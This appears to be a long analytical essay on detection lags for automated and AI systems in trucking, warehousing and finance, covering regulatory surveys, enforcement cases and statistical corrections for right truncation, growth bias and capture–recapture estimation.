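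By 2026, driverless trucking was a real but small business. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that some self-driving trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver. Aurora, the developer with the most visible expansion, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June and had agreed to supply 500 trucks to the freight carrier Hirschbach, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the company began rolling out a second generation of trucks with cheaper hardware in July. As of September, its competitor Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service but planned to do so by the end of the year.

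### What firms tell investors

The table leaves out the action lag, which is clear only for Amazon's warnings.

| What became known | Use began | Press or public knew | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's automated warnings and termination notices | August 2017 or earlier | 25 April 2019 | At least 1.6 years |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | 2014 | 2012 | None |
| Higher injury rates in warehouses with robots | 2014 | 29 September 2020 | 5.7–6.7 years |
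| Gatik's trucks without a safety driver | August 2021 | 8 November 2021 | 69–99 days |

Companies have reasons to publicise driverless trucks early. They need investors' money long before the trucks earn much, and freight carriers have to plan large orders years ahead. Trucks on public roads would also be hard to keep secret, especially as US companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies have fewer reasons to publicise software that issues disciplinary warnings to warehouse workers. Investors might like the savings, but a public description would also give unions and dismissed workers' lawyers something to use against the company.

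Announcements written for investors are therefore a good source on a company's plans but a poor one on its current operations. Kodiak described the safety case for its long-haul trucks, the argument that they are safe enough to run without a driver, as 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That is the company's own measure, and the last 7% could take longer than the first 93%. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports Aurora's forecast that its revenue would grow by 150% in 2027, but readers cannot work out from that how many of its trucks drive without anyone on board today.

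Production figures can also mislead readers about how many trucks are on the road. The company fitting out Aurora's trucks is aiming for an annual "run-rate" of 1,000 by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). It could meet that target by building about 83 trucks in December, even if far fewer than 1,000 were on the road.

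Publicity about a machine can also leave out its effect on jobs. Amazon has promoted Vulcan, a robot that picks and stows items. Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan was active in only a couple of warehouses and handled only the top and bottom shelves, but the reporter had to ask an executive whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might need fewer in future. Amazon's earlier internal goal of using automation to raise warehouse productivity by 25% by 2024 became public through a leaked memo, which Fortune (2022) described.

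Freight brokers, who find trucks for companies with goods to move, use AI that outsiders can't see but investors like to hear about. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, has promoted AI agents for jobs such as quoting prices. The table omits these agents because there is no firm date for their first use with real customers.

Outsiders would struggle to verify a broker's claims about such agents. Suppose a manufacturer emails a broker for a quote on moving a load from Dallas to Atlanta and gets one within a minute. The speed suggests software, but the manufacturer cannot tell whether an employee checked or corrected the price. A claim about "tasks completed" is no easier to interpret, because the broker could count quoting, booking, scheduling, tracking and invoicing one shipment as five tasks. An auditor would need the broker's logs to see which steps the agent had completed without help.

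## Finance: what supervisors know about AI in banks, insurers and trading firms

Financial supervisors can demand firms' internal records, but their most common way of learning about AI is an occasional survey, which firms can often decline to answer. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, can order a bank to hand over its records on a model. They first have to know which model to ask about, and the median large international bank in their 2024 survey reported 49 uses of AI.

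### How often supervisors ask

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked its members how they keep track of AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and published the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

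A large majority of the authorities collected some data on AI use, but usually ad hoc and from firms that chose to take part. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Over a third of those with supervisory powers had set up AI-related reporting for the firms they supervise. Several others relied on conversations with firms.

Survey frequency matters because a firm can start and stop using a system between surveys. A supervisor that surveyed insurers every January would have had one chance to learn of the invented home insurer's software before the newspaper story, while one that surveyed them every second January might have had none.

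The authorities named several obstacles. They do not share a definition of AI, and a few have none. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own. Surveys take up authorities' and firms' time, and the firms that answer voluntary ones are not representative. Many AI suppliers are outside financial regulators' remit. Authorities also struggle to judge how badly a firm would suffer if an AI service failed, and a questionnaire may not reveal this.

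They found it even harder to track specific dangers. Few collected any data on whether AI leads firms to buy and sell the same things at the same time. Many collected reports of cyber incidents, but these cover every kind of technology, so the AI cases are hard to pick out.

The public learns less than the supervisors do. Just over half of the supervisors that collect data on AI publish even the totals.

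Some authorities fill the gaps with public data, which can be misleading. The Financial Stability Board found that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks had levelled off over the previous three years, but a fortnightly US Census Bureau survey showed lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. The survey is better evidence here because it measures use directly, although it covers the largest institutions unevenly.

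Firms seem to be moving faster than this kind of monitoring. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed 628 firms, AI suppliers and financial authorities in 151 jurisdictions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon summarises what appears to be the same survey in *An eye on AI in financial services*. More than half of financial firms were experimenting with AI agents, and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. A supervisor who asks about AI once a year or less could therefore miss an agent's whole progress from first experiment to routine use. The comparison is rough, because the authorities answered the Financial Stability Board about a year earlier and may not supervise the firms in the later survey.

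### What British firms reported

Britain has one of the longer series of surveys, run by the Bank of England and the FCA in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Their *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. By 2026 it had reached 86%, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

The regulators warned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. The survey received answers from 118 firms in 2024 and 196 in 2026, and 105 of the 2026 respondents completed the full questionnaire.

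The share of firms reporting AI use can rise just because a different mix of firms answers the survey. In 2024, 75% of respondents used AI, including 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks, which implies about 66% for the rest. These two groups made up just under a third of the sample. If they had made up half, the overall figure would have been about 80%, without any firm changing what it did. AI use in British finance almost certainly grew between 2024 and 2026, but the 11-point increase is not a reliable measure of how much.

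More worryingly, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said in 2024 that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Firms mainly attributed their partial understanding to using models bought from others. Suppliers provided 17% of all AI uses in 2022, a third in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Their share of the uses that firms considered most important rose faster, from 35% to 53% in two years.

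In the 2026 survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these bought-in systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. If a bank has only its supplier's assurance that a model works, a supervisor who demands the bank's records will find no other evidence in them.

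The supervisor may have no power to question the supplier. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the UK government's website, warns that several AI and cloud companies are becoming critical to the financial system while "outside direct regulatory oversight". Britain has a scheme for supervising such companies, but the government must first designate each one. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry in April for failing to commit to designating the major AI and cloud companies.

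Supervisors' view of AI in finance is also incomplete because surveys of banks and insurers can't detect when customers use AI without going through a financial firm. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an FCA review in which about 26% of people trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice.

### The delay built into a survey

The 2026 survey closed on 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). The regulators published the results 87 days later, on 26 October, which is quick for a survey of this kind. Most of the delay comes from the two-year interval between surveys.

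If they keep to the same timetable, a system that a bank started using on 30 July 2026 could appear in the results after 88 days. One that started on 1 August would have to wait for the 2028 survey and would first appear almost 27 months after it began. For systems that start at random times, the average delay is half the interval between surveys plus the time needed to publish:

365 + 87 = 452 days, or about 15 months

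With a yearly survey, the average would fall to about nine months. Halving the publication time instead would save only about six weeks.

Even then, the public would not learn which bank used the system, because the published results are anonymous. This kind of survey ends the detection lag for a practice, such as banks' use of AI agents, but not for any particular deployment. Supervisors can also learn of a system at any time through their regular contact with a firm. The Bank of England has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). This may shorten the lag at the firms the Bank watches most closely.

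Policymakers meanwhile work with old numbers. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on 14 July 2026, used the 75% figure, which was by then nearly 20 months old, and noted that the regulators were working on an update. The kind of AI that firms used had changed even more than the number of users. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, accounted for 17% of AI uses. In 2026, generative AI, which produces text, code or other content, accounted for 56% of AI systems. The two categories are not identical, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it. Someone who relied on the old survey in the summer of 2026 would have thought that firms still mostly used AI to calculate scores.

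### Why one survey found 21% and another 75%

A government survey in early 2025 found that 21% of British firms in finance and real estate used AI, a few months after the regulators published their figure of 75%. Both figures can be right because they describe different groups of firms.

*AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses across the economy by telephone between February and May 2025. It weighted the answers to match the real mix of business sizes and sectors. Most businesses are small, so small firms largely determine the result. The regulators' survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, and its published percentages are unweighted shares of the firms that answered.

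Suppose a sector has 1,000 firms, of which 960 are small and 40 are large. If 19% of the small firms and 75% of the large ones use AI, then 21% of all firms do. A survey that reached only the large firms would find 75%.

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the two figures and explains the gap by firm size. Size probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) found that 36% of large businesses across the economy used AI, compared with 14% of those with fewer than ten employees. Firms in finance and real estate were about 1.3 times as likely to use AI as the average business (21% against 16%). If the same ratio held among large firms, about 47% of large firms in finance and real estate would have used it, which leaves 28 points unexplained.

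Differences in the sectors covered presumably explain some of the remainder. The government's category includes estate agents and property managers, which the regulators did not survey. The regulators' survey was also voluntary in 2026 and probably in 2024, and firms that use a lot of AI have more reason to respond than firms that use none.

The definition of AI also affects who gets counted as a user. The regulators counted any system that simulates human intelligence in tasks such as learning and decision-making. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in their survey, at 32% of uses. This method adds together many small decision trees, and lenders have long used it to score borrowers. In the government survey, 85% of the businesses that used AI had text tools such as ChatGPT, and only 21% reported machine learning. A mortgage broker with old scoring software might therefore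 count as an AI user in the regulators' survey but not in the government's.

DSIT and the regulators both rely on what firms report about themselves, so their surveys can miss shadow AI, the tools staff use without their employer's knowledge. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this reveals nothing about shadow AI.

The regulators' figure is the better starting point for estimating how many customers AI affects, because large banks and insurers serve most of the public. The government's figure is better for estimating how many firms a supervisor would have to contact. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives 45% for real estate in the government's second survey. If that category again includes finance, the two figures are still 41 points apart, down from 54.

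### Three cases: a crash, a lender and a trading firm

Supervisors can learn from surveys that a firm uses AI, but not whether a model has a fault. In the cases below, the fault mattered more than the model's existence.

The first is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which involved ordinary trading programs, not modern AI. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on the US stock market. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would sell 900. If its own selling then caused volume to double, it would sell 1,800. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, but the program finished in about 20 minutes. Share indices fell by a further 5 to 6% within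 minutes and then recovered most of the loss.

People in the market saw the crash as it happened, but nobody could immediately explain it. To reconstruct it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, had to combine records from many exchanges and firms. They published their joint reconstruction on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. By then the SEC had already acted. On 10 June, after 35 days, it approved rules that paused trading in a share whose price moved too fast.

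In those five months, investigators also missed a program used by Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In April 2015, US authorities accused him of manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash. They said he had used the software, modified in about June 2009, to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, although economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Despite close study of the crash, the public learned of his program almost six years after it was modified.

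Because the crash had been hard to reconstruct, the SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order from start to finish. It adopted the rule in July 2012, and brokers began reporting to the database in June 2020, ten years after the crash. Investigators can now see who placed an order and when, but they still have to ask the firm why its program placed it.

In a more recent case, the Massachusetts attorney general announced on 10 July 2025 that Earnest, an American student lender, would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it used AI and other automated rules to assess applicants. One of its models used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended, so two people with the same income and credit history could get different scores if they had gone to different colleges. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and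 Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Another rule, apparently in use until 2023, automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card.

Earnest may never have discovered the problem itself. The attorney general alleged that the company had failed to test its models for unfair effects on different groups, and a lender that does not test can go for years without noticing such effects. Rejected applicants could not have detected them either. If the immigration rule did end in 2023, the settlement came 1.5 to 2.5 years after the practice had stopped. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required Earnest to test its models for unfair effects and report to the attorney general, which gives the state information about the models that it previously lacked.

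The SEC's order of 16 January 2025 found that employees at Two Sigma, a large New York investment manager, had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019. The models' settings were in a database that many employees could alter without approval, and Two Sigma did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, so some funds earned more than they should have and others earned less. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost out and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

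The press reported the unauthorised changes at Two Sigma in October 2023, at least four and a half years after employees had spotted the weakness. The SEC took formal action about 15 months after the press reports. It also found that the firm had required some departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. Such a clause could discourage the people best placed to help a regulator detect problems sooner.

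| Case | Model in use | Problem known inside | First formal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 6 May 2010 | Reason for the crash unclear at first | 10 June 2010 |
| Earnest | Start unclear; immigration rule apparently until 2023 | No known date | 10 July 2025 |
| Two Sigma | By March 2019 | March 2019 or earlier | 16 January 2025 |

The flash crash got the fastest response, and it was the only one of these events that everybody could see. The SEC would have learned nothing new from a survey asking whether Two Sigma used computer models, because the firm has never hidden that it invests with them.

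### The case for general rules

Most of the supervisors that the Financial Stability Board interviewed prefer technology-neutral rules, which apply to any model that could cause losses or treat customers badly. They expect to add AI-specific rules only if those prove necessary.

There is a good argument for this, because a bank that misjudges borrowers does the same damage whether it used a neural network or a spreadsheet formula, so it should have to test both. Rules written only for AI would give firms a reason to argue that their models aren't AI, and definitions go out of date quickly in a field where the typical system changed within two years. The Earnest and Two Sigma cases also support the argument, because neither needed an AI law. Massachusetts relied on existing consumer protection and lending laws, and the SEC relied on the ordinary duties of investment advisers.

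Britain has taken this approach. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, issued principles for managing model risk in 2023. They apply to models of any kind, but the authority wrote them with AI in mind, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports strong support for this approach among firms, though they also wanted clearer guidance on how the general principles apply to AI. Firms would have to pay for any extra reporting, so their support is not independent evidence that the rules protect customers.

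General rules depend heavily on firms checking their own models. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. A firm may also identify a weakness and leave it in place, as Two Sigma did.

Checking one firm at a time can also miss a danger that several firms create together. Suppose 20 banks buy the same risk model. Each bank tests it and finds that it recommends selling when prices fall, which is sensible for a single bank. In a falling market, all 20 would sell at once and push prices down further. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal, but supervisors can't tell how likely it is in practice without knowing which firms use which model. A rule that treats AI like other software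 won't provide that information unless somebody adds a question about it.

Supervisors can ask firms about AI without writing new rules for it. The Financial Stability Board suggests adding a few questions about AI to the reports that firms already submit. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly.

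## What discovered cases reveal about undiscovered ones

The retail, logistics and finance cases give nine intervals between the start of a system or a problem and the day the press or public learned of it. They range from zero to almost ten years.

| Sector | What became known | Start | Press or public knew | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Rite Aid's facial recognition | October 2012 | July 2020 | 7.7–7.8 years |
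| Retail | Amazon's Project Nessie | 2014 | 2023 | 8.0–9.7 years |
| Retail | Instacart's price tests | 2023 | December 2025 | 1.9–2.9 years |
| Logistics | Amazon's automated warnings | August 2017 or earlier | April 2019 | At least 1.6 years |
| Logistics | Amazon's warehouse robots | 2014 | 2012 | None |
| Logistics | Gatik's trucks without a safety driver | August 2021 | November 2021 | 69–99 days |
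| Finance | Navinder Sarao's trading program | About June 2009 | April 2015 | About 5.8 years |
| Logistics | Higher injury rates in Amazon's warehouses with robots | 2014 | September 2020 | 5.7–6.7 years |
| Finance | Unauthorised changes to Two Sigma's models | Weakness known inside by March 2019 | October 2023 | At least 4.5 years |

In the last two rows, outsiders already knew about the technology and only later learned of the problem. The other seven intervals measure how long a system ran before outsiders learned of it. They average about 3.8 years, using the midpoint of each range and the minimum for Amazon's warnings, and their median is 2.4 years. Leaving out the robots and the driverless trucks, which the companies announced themselves, raises the average to 5.3 years. The table omits some cases, such as Earnest's lending model and C.H. Robinson's AI agents, because no public source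 gives a firm start date.

None of these averages is the typical lag for an AI system, because the table contains only systems that were discovered. Some of the resulting biases make the averages too short, and at least one makes them too long.

### Recent deployments and short lags

No system in the table started after 2023. Companies have deployed many since then, but the table can't include the ones that are still secret. A table compiled at the end of 2026 can include a system from January 2024 only if someone discovered it within three years, while a system from January 2014 could have stayed hidden for almost 13. Recent deployments therefore enter the data only if someone discovered them quickly, a bias called right truncation.

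Suppose outsiders discover hidden systems at a constant rate λ of 0.25 a year, and companies never retire them. The share still hidden after a years is e^(−λa), so 22% come to light in their first year. The true average lag is 1/λ, or four years. At the end of 2026, the discovered cases would look like this:

| Deployed at the start of | Share discovered by the end of 2026 | Average lag of the discovered systems |
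|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 96% | 3.5 years |
| 2020 | 83% | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 53% | 1.3 years |
| 2026 | 22% | 0.5 years |

In this example, outsiders have not become any faster at discovering AI systems, but someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that they had become seven times faster.

Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak, when people who take a long time to develop symptoms are not yet in the data. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, give an example from early 2020. The average time from catching COVID-19 to showing symptoms seemed to be 3.49 days, but correcting for these missing cases, known as right truncation, raised it to 4.69 days. The estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases rose from ten days to 14.

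The correction compares each case's lag only with lags short enough to have been observed by now. For a system deployed in January 2024, a researcher divides the probability of the observed lag by the probability of discovery within three years, which is 0.53 in the example. The researcher then chooses the λ that maximizes the joint probability of all the observed lags. The method requires a reliable start date for every case and an assumption about how the chance of discovery changes as a system ages.

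### Growth makes it worse

If companies deploy more systems every year, recent systems make up a larger share of the total, so short lags are even more common among discovered cases. A short calculation gives the size of this bias.

Let the number of new deployments grow at a continuous rate r. Systems that come to light today after a lag of a years must have started a years ago, when companies were deploying fewer of them by a factor of e^(−ra). Of the systems that started then, a share proportional to λe^(−λa) comes to light today. Multiplying the two gives:

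discoveries today with lag a ∝ e^(−ra) × λe^(−λa) = λe^(−(λ+r)a)

This is the same kind of curve as before, but it falls at rate λ + r instead of λ, so the average lag among cases discovered today is 1/(λ + r), not 1/λ.

With λ at 0.25 and deployments growing by 50% a year, r is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. The observed average is then 1/(0.25 + 0.405), or about 1.5 years, although the true average is four years. At that growth rate, companies start about 26 systems today for every one they started eight years ago, so there are far more chances for a quick discovery than a slow one. If deployments grew by 10% a year, the observed average would be 2.9 years. If they shrank by 10% a year, as might happen with an outdated technology, the bias would reverse and the observed average would be 6.9 years.

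Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, describe the same effect in contact tracing, where health workers start from a newly infected person and look for whoever infected them. In a growing epidemic, most possible infectors caught the disease recently, so the tracers see too many short intervals between infections. In the paper's simplest model, the rate that governs these intervals also rises by exactly r.

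Right truncation and growth bias are largely the same problem, a shortage of long lags in the data. It appears as truncation when researchers group cases by start date and as growth bias when they group them by discovery date. Charniga and colleagues warn against correcting for both at once, because this can make the delay look too long. They recommend grouping by start date and correcting for truncation, since the other method requires knowing the growth rate. Nobody knows that rate for hidden AI systems.

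### Systems that companies retire unnoticed

Companies also retire some systems before any outsider notices them. Suppose outsiders discover hidden systems at a rate λ, companies retire them at a rate q, and outsiders can't discover a system once it is retired. Discoveries and retirements of hidden systems then occur in the ratio λ to q, so outsiders eventually discover a share λ/(λ+q) of the systems. If λ and q are both 0.25 a year, outsiders discover half. If q rises to 0.75 a year, they discover a quarter.

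Retirement also shortens the observed lags, because a system has to come to light before its owner switches it off. Without growth, the average lag among discovered systems is 1/(λ+q). The trouble is that very different situations can produce the same average:

| Discovery rate λ | Retirement rate q | Average lag of discovered systems | Share ever discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 years | 50% |
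| 0.05 | 0.45 | 2 years | 10% |

The two rows have the same distribution of lags, not just the same average. A researcher could collect thousands of discovered cases and still not know whether outsiders had missed half of the systems or nine-tenths.

Outsiders discover some systems only after they are retired. According to the FTC, Amazon paused Nessie in 2019, about four years before the public learned of it. If outsiders eventually discover a fraction b of the retired systems, the share of all systems they ever discover rises to (λ + bq)/(λ + q). With λ and q both at 0.25 and b at 0.2, that share is 60% instead of 50%.

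These late discoveries also mean that how long a system stayed secret can't be used to infer how long it affected people. Nessie's detection lag was at least eight years, but the tool ran, with breaks, for only four to six years before the pause. A dataset therefore needs the retirement date as well as the discovery date. Late discoveries also make right truncation worse, because systems that companies retired last year may not be discovered until the 2030s.

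### Long-hidden cases make better stories

The table's average lag of 3.8 years may not be a minimum, even though all of these biases except late discovery make observed lags too short. If deployments had grown steadily by 50% a year, the average lag among discovered cases could not exceed 1/r, or about 2.5 years, however rarely outsiders discovered anything. Deployments may have grown more slowly, and with only seven cases, chance could explain part of the difference. But the table probably also contains too many systems that stayed hidden for a long time.

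A drugstore chain's secret scanning of customers' faces is more newsworthy if it lasted eight years than if it lasted eight weeks. Longer secret use also tends to leave more victims and documents, which makes a lawsuit or regulator's complaint more likely. Many of the dates in the table come from such lawsuits and complaints.

Suppose outsiders discover 50 systems one year after deployment and another 50 after six years, so the average delay is 3.5 years. If the press covers five of the quick discoveries and 25 of the slow ones, the average delay among the covered cases is 5.2 years. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the press favors slow discoveries when it covers AI systems, so we can't correct the table's average for it.

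Sudden, dramatic harms are also more likely than slow ones to appear in public records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its count of slow harms is probably too low for this reason.

More reports would not necessarily solve this. NASA runs a well-established voluntary scheme for reporting aviation safety problems, but according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend.

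### What economists learned from secret cartels

Economists who study cartels have worked on a very similar problem for decades. Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high, and competition authorities know only about the ones they catch. *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates the chance of detection from the durations of 184 cartels that US authorities indicted between 1961 and 1988.

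The model in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) assumes that new cartels form at random, that all cartels end at the same rate, λ, whatever their age, and that they end only when the authorities catch them. Durations then follow an exponential curve with an average of 1/λ, so researchers can estimate λ from the durations of known cartels. An average of 6.7 years, for example, gives a rate of about 0.15 a year.

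Bryant and Eckard concluded that a cartel's chance of indictment in a given year was at most 13 to 17%. Other economists later applied the same method to European Union cases and got about 13%, and García-Verdugo and colleagues got 10.7% for Spain. All three estimates depend on the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

The weakest of these assumptions is that cartels end only when someone catches them. Many collapse on their own, for instance when a member starts undercutting the others. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), by Joseph Harrington and Yanhao Wei, examines the consequences using a model in which a cartel can collapse or get caught in any year, much as an AI system can be retired or discovered.

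Their first result is that if all cartels face the same risks and new ones form at a constant rate, the cartels that authorities catch last as long, on average, as all cartels do. Discovery shortens a cartel's life, but authorities catch the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the caught ones are a representative sample.

However, researchers can estimate only the combined rate of collapse and discovery from the durations. The well-known 15% is therefore an upper limit on a cartel's yearly chance of being caught, and the share of cartels that escape detection could be anything from almost none to almost all. Many people have missed this. Harrington and Wei cite a brief to a US appeals court that used such estimates to claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, and they admit that one of them misread the 15% in an earlier paper.

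Differences between cartels add a further bias. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, so the known cartels include too many stable, long-lived ones. Easily detected cartels are also overrepresented, and these tend to be short-lived, which lowers the average lifespan of known cartels.

To estimate the net effect, Harrington and Wei narrowed a wide range of possible collapse and discovery rates using the durations of 224 known cartels formed between 1960 and 1985. These cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. They found that, as an estimate for all cartels, this average could be up to 15% too low or 10% too high, a modest error. They put a cartel's yearly chance of ending, through either collapse or discovery, at about 17%.

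Applying that modest error to AI systems would be a mistake. Harrington and Wei assumed that new cartels form at a constant rate, so their result leaves out growth bias, but AI deployments have grown quickly. AI systems also probably differ more in how easy they are to discover. Suppose half of all systems have a discovery rate of 1 a year, like software that sets prices anyone can compare on a phone, and the other half have a rate of 0.05, like software inside an insurer. After three years, outsiders would have discovered 95% of the visible systems and 14% of the hidden ones. Seven out of eight discovered systems would be the visible kind, and outsiders could learn very little about the insurer's software from their lags.

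Harrington and Wei also tried their method on cartels formed between 1985 and 2004, using records that stopped in 2004. The data barely changed the range of rates they had started with. They attributed this to the absence of long-lived cartels. When they removed every cartel that had lasted more than ten years from the older group, the estimates for that group became almost as uninformative. Companies have used generative AI widely for only about four years, so a similar analysis of it would also lack long delays.

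### Counting what two lists both missed

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two lists. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the formula to the biologists Petersen, who used it to count fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who used it to count waterfowl in 1930.

Suppose one list has 200 AI incidents, another has 150, and 30 incidents are on both. The first list therefore contains 30 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list should also contain about 20% of the total, which makes the total 1,000. In general:

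N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases they share. Together the lists contain 320 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 680 more are on neither list. The estimate is imprecise because the lists share only 30 cases. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 700 to 1,260.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists based on the same press reports violate it. Suppose there are 2,000 incidents and newspapers cover 500 of them. One database includes 200 of those 500, and another independently includes 150. They would share about 60 incidents, and the formula would give 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. That is a good estimate of how many incidents the newspapers covered, but it leaves out the other 1,500.

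This problem applies to the main AI incident databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles, using a service that processes over 150,000 of them a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also rely mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

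Errors in matching cases can distort the estimate too. If a researcher misses ten of the 30 matches between the lists, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the OECD monitor can split one incident across several entries when articles about it appear days, months or years apart. If the list of 150 described only 120 incidents, and still shared 30 with the other list, the correct estimate would be 800.

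No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate based on AI incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues did some of the preparation by merging three databases into 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. These totals don't show how many incidents the databases share, which the formula requires. The team also instructed the language model that matched the records to keep them separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for a database, but the missed matches would make a capture–recapture estimate too high. The databases' shared reliance on the press would make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

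The closest use in AI is on a much smaller scale. AI agents leave logs of their actions, but the logs can lose entries. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. It then estimated the total number of actions from two kinds of log and a record of the final state of the data the agents had worked on. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

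The final state was valuable because it did not depend on the logging system. Theodoro also simulated a subtler fault, in which the logs lost entries 20% more often for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before, and nothing in the output showed that the estimate had failed. An estimate from three press-based databases could look precise and be wrong in the same way.

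Economists have applied capture–recapture to cartels, treating companies as the animals. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, studied companies that the European Commission caught more than once between 1985 and 2005, and estimated a discovery rate below one-fifth. That rate is the chance of being caught in a given period, not the share of cartels that are ever caught. A cartel with a 15% chance of being caught each year has a 62% chance of being caught within six years. Ormosi treats his estimate as an upper limit, because companies that were never caught are probably better at hiding.

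The same method could in principle use companies that the press has exposed several times for their AI systems, such as Amazon, which accounts for four of the nine rows in the table of cases. But reporters who have exposed a company once are likely to watch it more closely and to have sources there. Ecologists call an animal "trap-happy" if being caught once makes it easier to catch again, and they have models that allow for this. Such a model would need many companies with repeated exposures, not just Amazon.

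### Data for a better estimate

A defensible estimate needs information about undiscovered systems, so somebody with legal powers would have to look for them. The simplest approach is to examine a random sample of companies.

Suppose an insurance regulator picks 100 insurers at random and orders them to list every automated claims system they have used on real customers since 2016, including retired ones, with the start and end dates of each. Researchers then check which systems the public already knew about, and when it learned of them. The insurers list 500 systems, and the public already knew about 60 of them.

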